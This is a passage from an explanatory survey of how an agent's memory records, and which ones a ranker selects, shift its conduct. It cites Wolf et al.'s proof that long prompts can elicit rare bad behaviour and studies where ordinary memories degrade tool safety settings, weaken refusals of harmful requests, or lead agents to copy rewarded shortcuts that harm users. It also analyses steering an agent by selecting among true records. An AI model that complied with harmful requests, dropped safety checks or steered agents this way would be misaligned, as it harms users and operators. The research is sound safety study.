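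The extension assumes that the order of the records doesn't matter, which is doubtful. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a model a thousand numbers scattered around 300, then switched abruptly to numbers around 700. The average of the model's predictions quickly settled on the new level, although their spread took longer to adjust. If the model had weighted every number equally, the first thousand would have outweighed the new ones for a long time. If agents treat memories similarly, the last few records in the prompt could outweigh a larger number of earlier ones. It is also unclear whether the extension should count records that favour neither side towards N, which would dilute the rest.

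### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on three instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a given statement was something the model would say. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They put up to 128 earlier questions in the context, with answers that fitted the persona, and measured the probability that the model would answer a new question with the yes or no that fitted the persona.

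They averaged the results of 100 randomly chosen sequences for each number of examples and each steering strength. They then fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona, and used the fits to predict results at steering strengths they had left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions correlated with the model's actual behaviour at 0.98, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The other two models gave similar results, although the correlation for crossover points fell to 0.91 on Qwen.

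These figures are impressive for an equation with four adjustable parameters, but they come from a narrow test. The held-out data covered new steering strengths but no new personas or kinds of text, so an operator would still have to measure some responses for an untested persona before calculating its N*. Every example had the same format as the final question, and none conflicted with the others. The equation was also fitted to averages, whereas an agent sees one set of records, which might be unusually persuasive or weak.

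The equation extended somewhat beyond rare, dark personas. For traits that the models already showed fairly often, the correlation was 0.87. It was 0.96 in a task where the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news sentiment. That task has three possible answers, so the result goes slightly beyond the two-way case. The task also needed substantially more examples than the personas did.

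### Whether the model is really updating beliefs

A good fit doesn't prove that a model reasons by Bayes' rule. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a related formula and compared it with three non-Bayesian curves on seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The average errors were almost identical, at 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the others. However, when the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data from small models trained on artificial text, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest most accurately. Predicting later behaviour from early data is more useful than fitting the full data closely if the aim is to foresee a threshold before an agent reaches it.

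Evidence from inside the networks is more direct. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small models on sequences from known random sources, such as loaded dice. Each source had its own direction in the model's internal activity. As a sequence went on, the model's state became a weighted mixture of these directions, with weights close to the probabilities Bayes' rule would give. They also repeated the persona test of Bigelow and colleagues on a full-sized language model, and found that similar weights rose with the evidence as a Bayesian probability would.

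They also found two cases where this account fails. When a source wasn't in its training data, the model often used a separate set of internal directions to learn the pattern from scratch. When the researchers hid a string of balanced brackets among random symbols, so that no short summary of the text was enough to predict what came next, the neat mixture disappeared. An agent's notes about an unfamiliar job might therefore teach it something new without making any known persona more likely.

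*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) adds a floor and a ceiling to the formula, so a behaviour can level off well below 100% however many examples the model reads. It also examines whether a model that follows the curve has inferred the underlying structure or is only copying recent patterns. For a purchasing agent, copying would probably affect only orders like the stored ones, while a change of persona could affect other decisions too.

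### A proof that long enough prompts can bring out rare behaviour

The equation describes measured curves. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove something more general but less practical: under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it out. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a bad and a good component:

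P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

Here w is the starting weight of the bad component and must be greater than zero. The proof also assumes that P₋'s average score stays below some negative level after any prompt, and that the two components stay distinguishable. This last assumption means that when P₋ writes a text sentence by sentence, each new sentence must, on average, raise the log odds of P₋ over P₊ by more than a fixed amount β, however long the text already is.

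Given these assumptions, the proof builds the prompt from sentences that P₋ itself would write. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by at least e^β on average, so after enough of them the bad component dominates and the whole model behaves almost as it does. To bring the model's expected score within ε of the bad level, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

n = (1/β) · [log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

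Because w appears inside a logarithm, making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 6.9/β sentences to the number needed. In Bigelow and colleagues' notation, log(w/(1 − w)) is the prior b, β corresponds to γ, and repetition is not discounted. Wolf and colleagues also show that the argument still holds if β shrinks as the text gets longer, in proportion to 1/n^η with η below 1. The evidence then grows as n^(1−η), which is the form Bigelow and colleagues use. The guarantee would fail if each sentence's contribution shrank so fast that the total stayed finite.

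The required length can be short. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β lies between 5 and 20 for the behaviours they tested on Llama models, and log(1/w) between 18 and 30. If w is one in 100 million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a length of 4.4, so five sentences would be enough. In an experiment with the chat model Llama 2 13B, behaviour changed after a few sentences.

The theorem doesn't establish that five retrieved records could corrupt an agent. Its sentences come from the bad component, and with β = 5 each is typically about 150 times likelier to come from that component than from the good one. Most notes about work are much weaker evidence. A careful buyer and a reckless one could both have written "The cheapest quote arrived on Tuesday", so the sentence hardly favours either. The theorem also establishes only that a suitable text exists, whereas a ranker must choose k records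 from its store.

The experiment also had a source of sentences that a ranker lacks. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a second copy to behave badly and took the sentences from that. The theorem's proof needs a component that behaves badly after every prompt, so it doesn't cover every behaviour with a non-zero probability, though people often summarise it that way. The formula doesn't give the minimum length, since a shorter text might work.

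If a developer puts well-behaved text before the prompt, the prompt needed to guarantee bad behaviour grows in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own good replies also count against the bad component. Records of an agent's good conduct would presumably have the same effect when the ranker includes them. In the experiment, however, a standard protective prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence.

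Training might also make a behaviour rarer and easier to bring out at the same time. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, though they found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without training on human feedback. Arora and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that instruction training lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour without changing how readily the model picked it up from examples. In the purchasing case, a lower prior with the same γ would mean that it takes more records to reach the crossover. That could be enough to protect an agent with five slots but not one with a hundred.

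### Larger models and less uniform text

Bigelow and colleagues repeated their test on Llama-3.1-70B and again obtained a correlation of 0.98. This model began to match the persona after "merely a few examples", while the smaller models often needed more. If larger models generally need fewer examples, the crossover could fall within the slot limits of ordinary memory systems as models improve. However, one larger model from the same family isn't enough to establish a trend.

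Another test on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, Llama 3.3, used subtler evidence. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave the model up to 32 harmless facts about a historical figure's life, written as first-person answers that never named the person. They then asked the model about its name, birthplace, era and occupation. It took on the figure's identity more often as the number of facts grew. A single open description of the character in the system prompt made it do so in every answer. The number of records needed therefore probably depends on how clearly each one points to a persona.

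In the same study, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal activity whether it treated a statement as true. Facts in the context changed what the model said but barely changed this internal measure. Applied to the purchasing case, this indicates that the records altered the agent's persona more than its beliefs. The agent could still act on that persona, so the order would be no safer.

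Ordinary records also vary more than a list of matching answers. *Stories in Space* (2026) points out that learning from uniform examples is fairly steady, while a model's responses to free-form text can change irregularly and in jumps. The paper tracks these changes by asking a model about a concept after each sentence of a story. An agent's notes are closer to stories than to yes-or-no questions, so one striking episode might move the log odds more than ten routine ones, and a later episode might reverse the change.

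In some contexts, new evidence has little effect. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled on simulated slot machines for up to 50 rounds after a prompt had told it that it was poor, middle-income or rich. The "poor" player's rating of the risk stayed near 65 and had a correlation of only 0.03 with the round number. The "middle" player's rating rose a little in the first five rounds and then levelled off. This suggests that a role the operator states at the start can persist through a long run of experience. It doesn't refute the persona equation, because the results of a bet are evidence more about the machine than about the player's character.

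## When ordinary memories change an agent's conduct

An agent's memory store collects all kinds of records, including its user's tastes and lessons that suited earlier jobs. Several research groups have tested how such records affect an agent when nobody has tampered with the memory. They found that some agents skip safety checks and answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. These changes could come from what the agent stored, from which records the system selected, or simply from having extra text in the prompt. Few of the experiments distinguish between these causes.

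### Private habits in professional tool calls

Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. The model chooses the settings for each call, and users rarely check them before the program runs. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's private habits affect the settings an agent chooses at work. In one example, a user who likes to skim novels asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, using a tool that can check the data in a "comprehensive" or a "quick" way. An agent that remembers the user's reading habits may choose "quick" because of them, even though they are no reason to do so.

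The researchers built 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five traits and seven professional fields, such as healthcare, finance and law. The traits were impatience, extreme thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance. Every scenario had a tool, a request and a fixed rule for which tool settings counted as degraded, such as less logging, fewer retries or no approval step. Each model handled each request under three conditions, with no memories, neutral memories or biased memories. The biased set held five or six episodes from the user's private life that displayed the trait. The neutral set had the same format and length but described other everyday events that did not display the trait.

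For each condition c, the degradation rate is the share of a tool's critical settings P* that moved from their no-memory value to a degraded one. If D_c is the set of settings that moved, then

r_c = |D_c| / |P*|

The drift is the difference between the rates for biased and neutral memories:

Δ = r_b − r_n

If a tool has four critical settings, and biased memories degrade two of them while neutral memories degrade none, Δ is 0.5. Dabas and colleagues ran each condition five times and averaged the results. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, degradation rates were 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones, so the mere presence of memories explains little of the effect.

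The researchers selected the scenarios for strong effects, so these rates don't estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each scenario, GPT-5.2 attempted it, and Claude then revised it over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible. The researchers kept the strongest version after checking that it was realistic and that the memories were irrelevant to the task. Most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2 did, so the effect wasn't just a quirk of that model.

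Claude could see the tool's settings when it wrote the memories, so it could reuse words such as "quick". To prevent this, Dabas and colleagues gave each scenario the biased memories from another scenario with the same trait, making sure that they shared no terms with the new request or its settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift (0.632, down from 0.742), while GPT-5.4 kept only 41% (0.177, down from 0.430). Shared wording strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. Keyword search and, to some extent, embedding search favour records that share wording with the request, so a ranker may tend to pick the records that cause the most drift.

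The researchers also varied the proportion of biased memories in the set and found that even a small share could produce nearly the full effect. The belief-updating equation does not determine whether neutral memories would dilute the biased ones. In these scenarios they seem to do so very little, so a single memory of a stray preference might be enough to change a setting.

### Preferences stored without their setting

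In the tests described so far, the model read the whole memory set, and each record included its private context. Dabas and colleagues also ran a version in which a simulated user revealed the preferences over several turns of conversation. Three widely used memory systems (Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem) then selected what to store and retrieve. Biased memories still degraded far more settings than neutral ones.

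These systems often stored a preference without the situation it came from, then retrieved it because of a superficial similarity to the task. A story about skimming novels might be stored as "prefers quick options". The model then receives what reads like a general instruction, with no indication that the preference was about novels. A good ranker could still leave the record out, but much of the damage happened when the system wrote it. Storage and retrieval both varied in this test, so it can't show how much each contributed.

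In *ConMem*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a similar error. A user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the agent stores the note "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later, the user wants a steakhouse for a birthday, and the agent filters out the beef dishes. In the paper's dataset, users judged whether an agent should store each of 1,079 candidate memories, and rejected 300. Inferring too much accounted for 55 cases, confusing one person with another for 15, and applying a memory in the wrong context for 31, or 2.9% of all candidates. This last category is the closest to tool drift, and its small share suggests that the problem is less common than the selected scenarios might imply. However, users judged notes rather than an agent's conduct, and an agent might never act on a bad note.

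### How irrelevant memories act inside the model

To see what biased memories do inside a model, Dabas and colleagues studied Llama 3.3 70B. They filled in each tool call up to the critical setting, so that the model's next token would decide it. As in activation steering, they then derived a direction v in the model's internal activity for each trait, here from system prompts that told the model to show the trait in every tool call or to do the opposite. The effect of a memory set along this direction is

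shift = (activity with memories − activity without) · v / |v|

Biased memories moved the activity further along v than neutral ones did for all five traits. The researchers then took 66 tool calls that biased memories had degraded and pushed the activity the other way, using a direction estimated from other scenarios. This restored the correct value in 49 of them (74%).

The memories contained no orders, yet they affected the model in much the same way as an explicit instruction. This doesn't show whether the model was following an implied instruction or had come to care more about speed. A prompt to put speed first in every decision could have either effect, so the direction v may represent both.

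### Real tools and other memory systems

Dabas and colleagues also used a language model to scan 6,062 publicly listed tools for settings that a personal trait might affect. It flagged 608 of them, about 10%. They then copied the descriptions of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools and tried to induce drift with the same process of repeated revision. They succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made a project public instead of private, though it contained code for regulated health data. As before, the figures show where drift is possible, not how often it occurs.

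*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reran the 105 scenarios on six models with four memory systems. On average, the models failed 39% of the scenarios without memory and between 61% and 76% with it, depending on the system. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate rose from 22.9% to between 77.1% and 91.4%. These results support the original finding, but they aren't an independent replication, because the two teams share an author and used the same scenarios. The second team also had no neutral memories for comparison, and it used a language model for scoring instead of the first team's fixed rules. The high failure rate without memory means that many of these failures would have happened anyway.

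### Personal histories and harmful requests

True memories can also make a harmful request look innocent. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a user who often goes hiking asks how to start a dangerous fire. An agent without memory refuses, but one that remembers the hikes assumes the question is about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

Guo and colleagues gave agents the conversation histories of ten simulated people, who talked about work, hobbies and plans. They made the same harmful requests with and without memory, using five models and five memory systems. Every system retrieved three memories per request. With memory, the agents helped with a larger share of the requests in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The smallest rise was from 23.1% to 26.8%, for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, and the largest was from 9.0% to 30.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2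 with LDAgent.

In a further test, the researchers added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness. Compliance rose mainly when the theme matched the type of harmful request, and otherwise stayed about the same or fell, so the amount of text can't fully explain the effect. A ranker based on similarity of meaning will tend to retrieve the matching memories, which give the request an innocent explanation. But adding conversations also changed the contents of the store, so the test doesn't measure the effect of ranking alone.

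This looks more like a change of belief than a change of priorities. The agent may oppose arson as much as before but now think the user wants a campfire. Measurements of internal activity in one small model, Qwen3-8B, fit this interpretation. With memories in the context, its activity on harmful requests moved closer to its activity on harmless ones. Having the user state a harmful purpose outright would test the interpretation.

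### Work experience that weakens refusals

Notes about an agent's own work can have a similar effect, even when all the work was harmless. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing problems from a standard collection of real software issues and summarized what it had learned as strategies. When the researchers then asked it to write harmful code, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25%.

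The weights stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the change. But the researchers put the strategies in the context themselves, without having a ranker choose among them. They also didn't test harmless text of the same length, which might have weakened refusals too. When they told the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide for itself, refusals recovered only to 66.9%. If the agent had simply been treating old notes as orders, this reminder should have helped more.

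*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control for prompt length. The team is separate from Shao's but shares several members with Guo's. Their agents built up experience from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, and retrieved the three most relevant records at each step. On three tests of harmful requests, all seven models carried out more of the requests with experience than without it, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. For the control, the researchers removed the records and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that each model carried out.

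| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions had little effect, which rules out length as the main cause. But the instructions weren't records of past work, so the control can't show whether some kinds of record are safer than others. Some evidence comes from a later test, in which the rise in harmful behaviour was much smaller when the researchers added records of the agent refusing harmful tasks, although the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

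Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the records described how to get something done, such as opening a cupboard and placing an object inside, and contained nothing about when to stop. This seems to have made the agents more inclined to act. In other cases, the agent had only learned the correct output format from the record, which let it finish a harmful task it had previously tried but failed to complete. These made up 18% to 39% of the safe-to-unsafe cases in the household test and up to 17% in the browser test. Because the agent had become more capable in these cases but no more willing to cause harm, the rise in harmful actions overstates the change in its apparent values.

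### Copying actions that earned good ratings

Some records include how people rated the result, which gives an agent another reason to repeat an action. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case listed past actions and the feedback they received, then presented a new request where the best-rated kind of action would harm the user or the business. In one, the agent's record showed that calm reassurance had earned good ratings. A user then said they had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

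With the records, the seven models gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of cases on average. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst, but both were unsafe more than 60% of the time. Without the records, no model gave an unsafe answer. The effect is large, but the researchers designed the records to point towards the wrong action. A real history would contain more mixed feedback, and a ranker would have to pick out the misleading part. The researchers also compared these records only with having none, so the result doesn't show whether other records would have had the same effect.

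It is unclear whether these answers reflect changed priorities. A service agent that has seen refunds earn top ratings might still be trying to follow its operator's wishes, and have concluded that the operator wants refunds. Stating the refund policy in the request would test this. The medical example is harder to explain this way, since hardly anyone could believe that a gunshot victim mainly needs breathing exercises. In that case, the model may simply have been continuing the pattern in its context.

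Shao and colleagues also ran a customer service agent through 100 rounds with simulated users, testing it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. The belief-updating equation predicts such a jump near its crossover point, but a single influential record could also cause one. A ranking intervention could distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter would restore the memory store from round 60, keep the refund record out of the context, and see whether the agent behaved well again. A single run, tested on ten requests at a time, is weak evidence that collapses are usually sudden.

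### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 40 cases of the same design on 11 newer models. The percentages of unsafe answers below are averages over those models.

| Setting | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 |

The result held up well in customer service and medicine. In sales, ten of the models already gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of cases without any records, whereas Shao and colleagues had found none in that condition. The sales cases are therefore weaker evidence about memory than the others. The two teams also share some members.

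Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any setting, with or without records. The previous version, Claude Sonnet 4, had been unsafe in more than 60% of cases in the earlier study. This suggests that training can stop a model from copying rewarded shortcuts, though neither team investigated why the two versions differed. But with other kinds of memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted in the tests by Dabas and colleagues and became less safe with experience in those by Zhao and colleagues. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that handles one kind of record well will handle the others well.

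Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), an outside team, tested six small models on the same cases in *ANCHOR* before training them further. The models resisted the shortcut in 54% to 73% of cases and copied it in the other 27% to 46%. The larger models in the original study copied it more often. This might be because stronger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, but the two teams may also have judged the answers differently.

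Accumulated text can also make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid commands in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models. For Qwen3-32B, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%, though for two of the others the difference was a single attack. Thirty-four of the network's 100 most popular posts were about safety, which probably explains the improvement. The agents load this file every time, so no ranker was involved, but the result fits the other studies in that the direction of the change depends on the text's content.

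### Whether selection alone would have the same effect

Most of these experiments changed which text the model read by changing what was in the store.

| Experiment | What differed between conditions | Control for extra text |
|---|---|---|
| Dabas and colleagues, full memory set | The trait shown in the memories | Matched neutral memories |
| Dabas and colleagues, three memory systems | What the user had said, and so what the systems stored and retrieved | Neutral memories |
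| Guo and colleagues | Memories or none, then the theme of the memories | Non-matching themes |
| Shao and colleagues | Strategies or rated records, or none | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Work experience or none | Longer instructions |

These experiments still bear on selection, because stored records affect an agent only if it reads them. If a store held both the neutral and the biased memories from a tool-drift scenario, and two ranking rules each retrieved a different set, the settings should differ as much as they did in the experiment. The experiments don't show whether the rules in real systems would retrieve such different sets from the same store, or how often.

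Few experiments hold the memory store fixed, vary only the ranking, and measure the agent's conduct. The closest is by Zhang and colleagues, who reran the tool-drift scenarios. They kept the store and the model the same but added a small filter that rescored the memories the search had found and passed the highest-scoring ones to the model. With GPT-4o-mini on an agent system called OpenClaw, the filter cut the rate at which memories from one part of a user's life intruded on an unrelated task from 27.0% to 3.5%. For example, a private illness might turn up in a work email. The filter also reduced compliance with harmful requests that innocent-looking memories had made seem legitimate, from 16.8% to 4.4%.

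This is good evidence that memory selection can change an agent's conduct even when the stored memories stay the same. But the researchers trained the filter to exclude unsuitable memories, so the result doesn't show the effect of an ordinary change, such as giving recent memories more weight. Most of the intrusions are also better described as lapses of discretion than as changes in the agent's goals.

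Zhao and colleagues varied the number of records retrieved and found that GPT-4o became less safe as it received more. The number retrieved is one aspect of selection, but the agent kept writing new records during each run, so its store could also have differed between runs.

Researchers have compared selection methods more cleanly when measuring performance. In *MemComposer* (2026), every method chose from the same pool of retrieved records for each task, so any difference in results came from the method. One method put the most similar of ten records first, and another put the longest first. When the agent received all ten, only their order differed, which separates the effect of order from the effect of choice. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) gave a small model five of ten facts. The model answered 23.3% of questions correctly when it received the most recent facts, and 36.3% when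 the facts were chosen based on the question. When the necessary fact was among the five, accuracy was almost the same under both rules (70.7% and 73.2%), so nearly all the difference came from which facts the model received.

A ranking intervention would also work for conduct. Researchers could copy one of Zhao and colleagues' agents along with the memory store it had built, then send every copy the same harmful requests. One copy would receive the three records most similar to each request, another the three most recent, and a third would receive three chosen at random. If the copies refused equally often, the drop in refusals would be due to the store as a whole, and changing the ranker would do little to restore them. If their refusal rates differed widely, whoever set the ranking rule could considerably influence what the agent was willing to do.

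## Steering by choosing among true records

An operator can steer the purchasing agent through its ranking rule even if every stored record is accurate and no outsider has added any. More familiar ways of misleading an agent leave traces. A lie puts a false statement in the context that someone can check against the facts, an instruction appears in the text as an order, and a planted record is a new item in the store, often with a date and a source. Selecting among true records leaves none of these traces, so an investigator has to compare what the model read with what the store held.

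Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, define this kind of deception in two parts. Each piece of evidence must agree fully with the facts, which they call "local truth". Together, the pieces must produce a "global lie", meaning that they make a fabricated explanation H_f more believable than the real one H_r:

P(H_f | E) > P(H_r | E)

E is the evidence the reader sees. The condition concerns only the effect on the reader, so a ranker could meet it by accident. For example, a ranker that favours recent records would meet the condition if the supplier's failures all happened to be old.

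### Ten records and three slots

Imagine that the agent is deciding whether to order from a supplier without checking its safety certificate. Ten true records bear on whether this is safe, three for and seven against. Each favourable record doubles the odds that the order is safe, and each unfavourable one halves them. If the agent starts from even odds and reads everything, it gets

odds = 2³ × (1/2)⁷ = 1/16

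or a probability of about 0.06. If it reads only the three favourable records, the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is about 0.89. An agent that orders whenever the probability is at least 0.5 would refuse in the first case and buy in the second. The selection has changed its estimate of the risk but not its priorities.

How far a selector can push the estimate depends on how many slots it has to fill.

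| Records shown | Highest probability possible | Lowest probability possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With seven slots to fill, the ranker has to include at least four unfavourable records, and no selection leads the agent to order. This protection disappears if the software lets the ranker return fewer records than the context has room for. Random selection would rarely produce the most misleading set, since only one of the 120 possible sets of three records is all favourable. Twenty-two of the 120, including that one, leave the probability above 0.5.

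The calculation treats the records as independent. If all seven unfavourable records described the same late delivery, they should count roughly as one, and the full store would give odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the order. Leaving out six of the seven would then be reasonable, so an uneven selection doesn't prove that anyone is steering the agent.

### An agent that knows the rule

An agent that knew its ranker put favourable records first should learn much less from seeing three of them. Suppose two-thirds of the records about safe orders are favourable, and one-third of those about unsafe orders, so that a favourable record picked at random would double the odds that an order is safe. When the ranker picks the records, the agent can infer only that at least three of the ten are favourable. This has a 99.7% chance of happening if the order is safe and a 70.1% chance if it isn't, so the probability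 of safety rises from 0.50 to just 0.59. If the store held 100 relevant records, at least three would almost certainly be favourable either way, and the agent's estimate should stay at 0.50.

However, knowing the rule doesn't make an agent immune. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who thinks a defendant has a 0.3 probability of being guilty and who convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. A prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case chooses what investigation to carry out. The judge knows which investigation was chosen, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result honestly. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always revealed whether the defendant was guilty would lead to a conviction 30% of the time.

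The prosecutor can do better with a less informative investigation. It returns the result g for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones:

P(g) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(guilty | g) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The judge therefore convicts 60% of the time, despite knowing that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

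No investigation can achieve more than this. Bayes' rule requires the judge's probability of guilt, averaged over the possible results, to equal the starting value of 0.3. If the judge convicts in a share x of cases, each time with a probability of at least 0.5, the average is at least 0.5x, so x can't exceed 0.6. In general, for a prior p below the threshold t,

x ≤ p / t

The same limit applies to the purchasing agent if p is its prior probability that a supplier is safe. A committed selector could show reassuring records for every safe supplier and for three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. The agent would then order in 60% of cases, and half of those orders would be unsafe. If the agent required a 0.9 probability that a supplier is safe before ordering, it would order in at most 33% of cases, and unsafe orders would drop from 30% of all requests to about 3%. A high threshold for risky actions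 therefore protects the agent substantially, even when the selector is working against it.

The limit applies to the average over many requests, so it doesn't protect any single request. It also assumes that the selector can design any evidence. A ranker can only choose among existing records, so it may fall short of 60% if unsafe suppliers seldom have favourable ones. But the limit doesn't apply to an agent that takes records at face value. A selector could get that agent to order whenever the store held enough favourable records, whether or not the supplier was safe.

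Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor can't hide or change a result after seeing it. A fixed ranking program roughly fits this assumption, because someone sets the rule before the request arrives. But the agent has to know the rule, and an operator can change the weights without telling it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out that language-model advisers usually speak after seeing the relevant input and can't bind themselves to a policy that others can verify. A model that chose records case by case would have the same problem.

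Agents also may not reason as well as the judge does. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models on 62 persuasion games and related settings with known theoretical solutions. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, came close enough to the theory to be used in further experiments. Both were reasoning models from early 2025, so current models may do better.

### When silence should count as bad news

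A receiver can also learn from what a selector leaves out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a sender who can prove any true claim may reveal everything. Suppose suppliers have safety scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each supplier can either prove its score or stay silent. If buyers assumed that a silent supplier had the average score of 3, suppliers with a 4 or 5 would prove their scores. The silent ones would then average 2, so suppliers with a 3 would prove theirs too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and suppliers with a 2 would do the same. Only suppliers with a 1 would stay silent, so buyers could infer that any silent supplier had a 1. Economists call this "unraveling".

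By the same reasoning, an agent that received no safety record should assume the worst, but only if it knows that the ranker had one to show. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unraveling fails when the receiver is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none. An agent that can't see its own store is usually in this position.

For example, suppose 10% of suppliers fail inspection, and the store holds inspection results for a share r of them, chosen without regard to the result. The ranker shows every pass and hides every failure. If the agent sees no result, the probability that the supplier would fail is

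0.1 / (1 − r + 0.1r)

This is 100% if the store holds a result for every supplier, 53% if it holds one for nine in ten, 18% for half, and 11% for a tenth, which is barely above the starting rate. An agent that doesn't know r can't tell whether a missing result is cause for alarm.

*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists other reasons unraveling can fail, including disclosure costs and claims that the sender can only partly verify. A slot limit works much like a disclosure cost, because showing a safety record means leaving out something else. The sender may therefore have an innocent reason to leave out even a good result.

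*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that unraveling can also stop early when the receiver has few possible actions. If the agent treats silent suppliers as average and orders whenever the expected score is at least 3, suppliers can win orders without proving their scores, and the agent buys from those with a 1 as readily as from those with a 5. The paper identifies conditions under which a sender without commitment can do as well as the prosecutor.

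### What models do with one-sided evidence

In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how much the mix of genuine arguments in a model's context changes the position it takes. They collected 517 supporting and 498 opposing arguments on 107 American controversies from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website. Each model answered neutrally worded questions when given no arguments, arguments from one side only, a three-to-one mix, or equal numbers from both sides. They ran five models on every issue and four others on the ten issues where those five disagreed most.

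The models generally moved towards the side with more arguments. With no arguments in its context, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed it 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against. A model that fully discounted one-sided evidence would have moved much less, although nothing in the prompts suggested that anyone had filtered the arguments.

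A single contrary argument could undo the effect. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act every time after reading only arguments against it, but only 6.7% of the time when one argument for the law was included. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which one dissenting argument shifted their position by more than 50%. If memories work similarly, a selector would have to exclude almost all unfavourable records.

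On some issues, even one-sided arguments didn't move the models. With no arguments, models took the same side at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue. A few shifts went against the arguments, as when arguments against a TikTok ban made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% more favourable to the ban. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time when given no arguments, but it stopped refusing when given any, even a balanced set. The study measured opinions on public controversies, so it doesn't show how often a biased selection would change what an agent buys.

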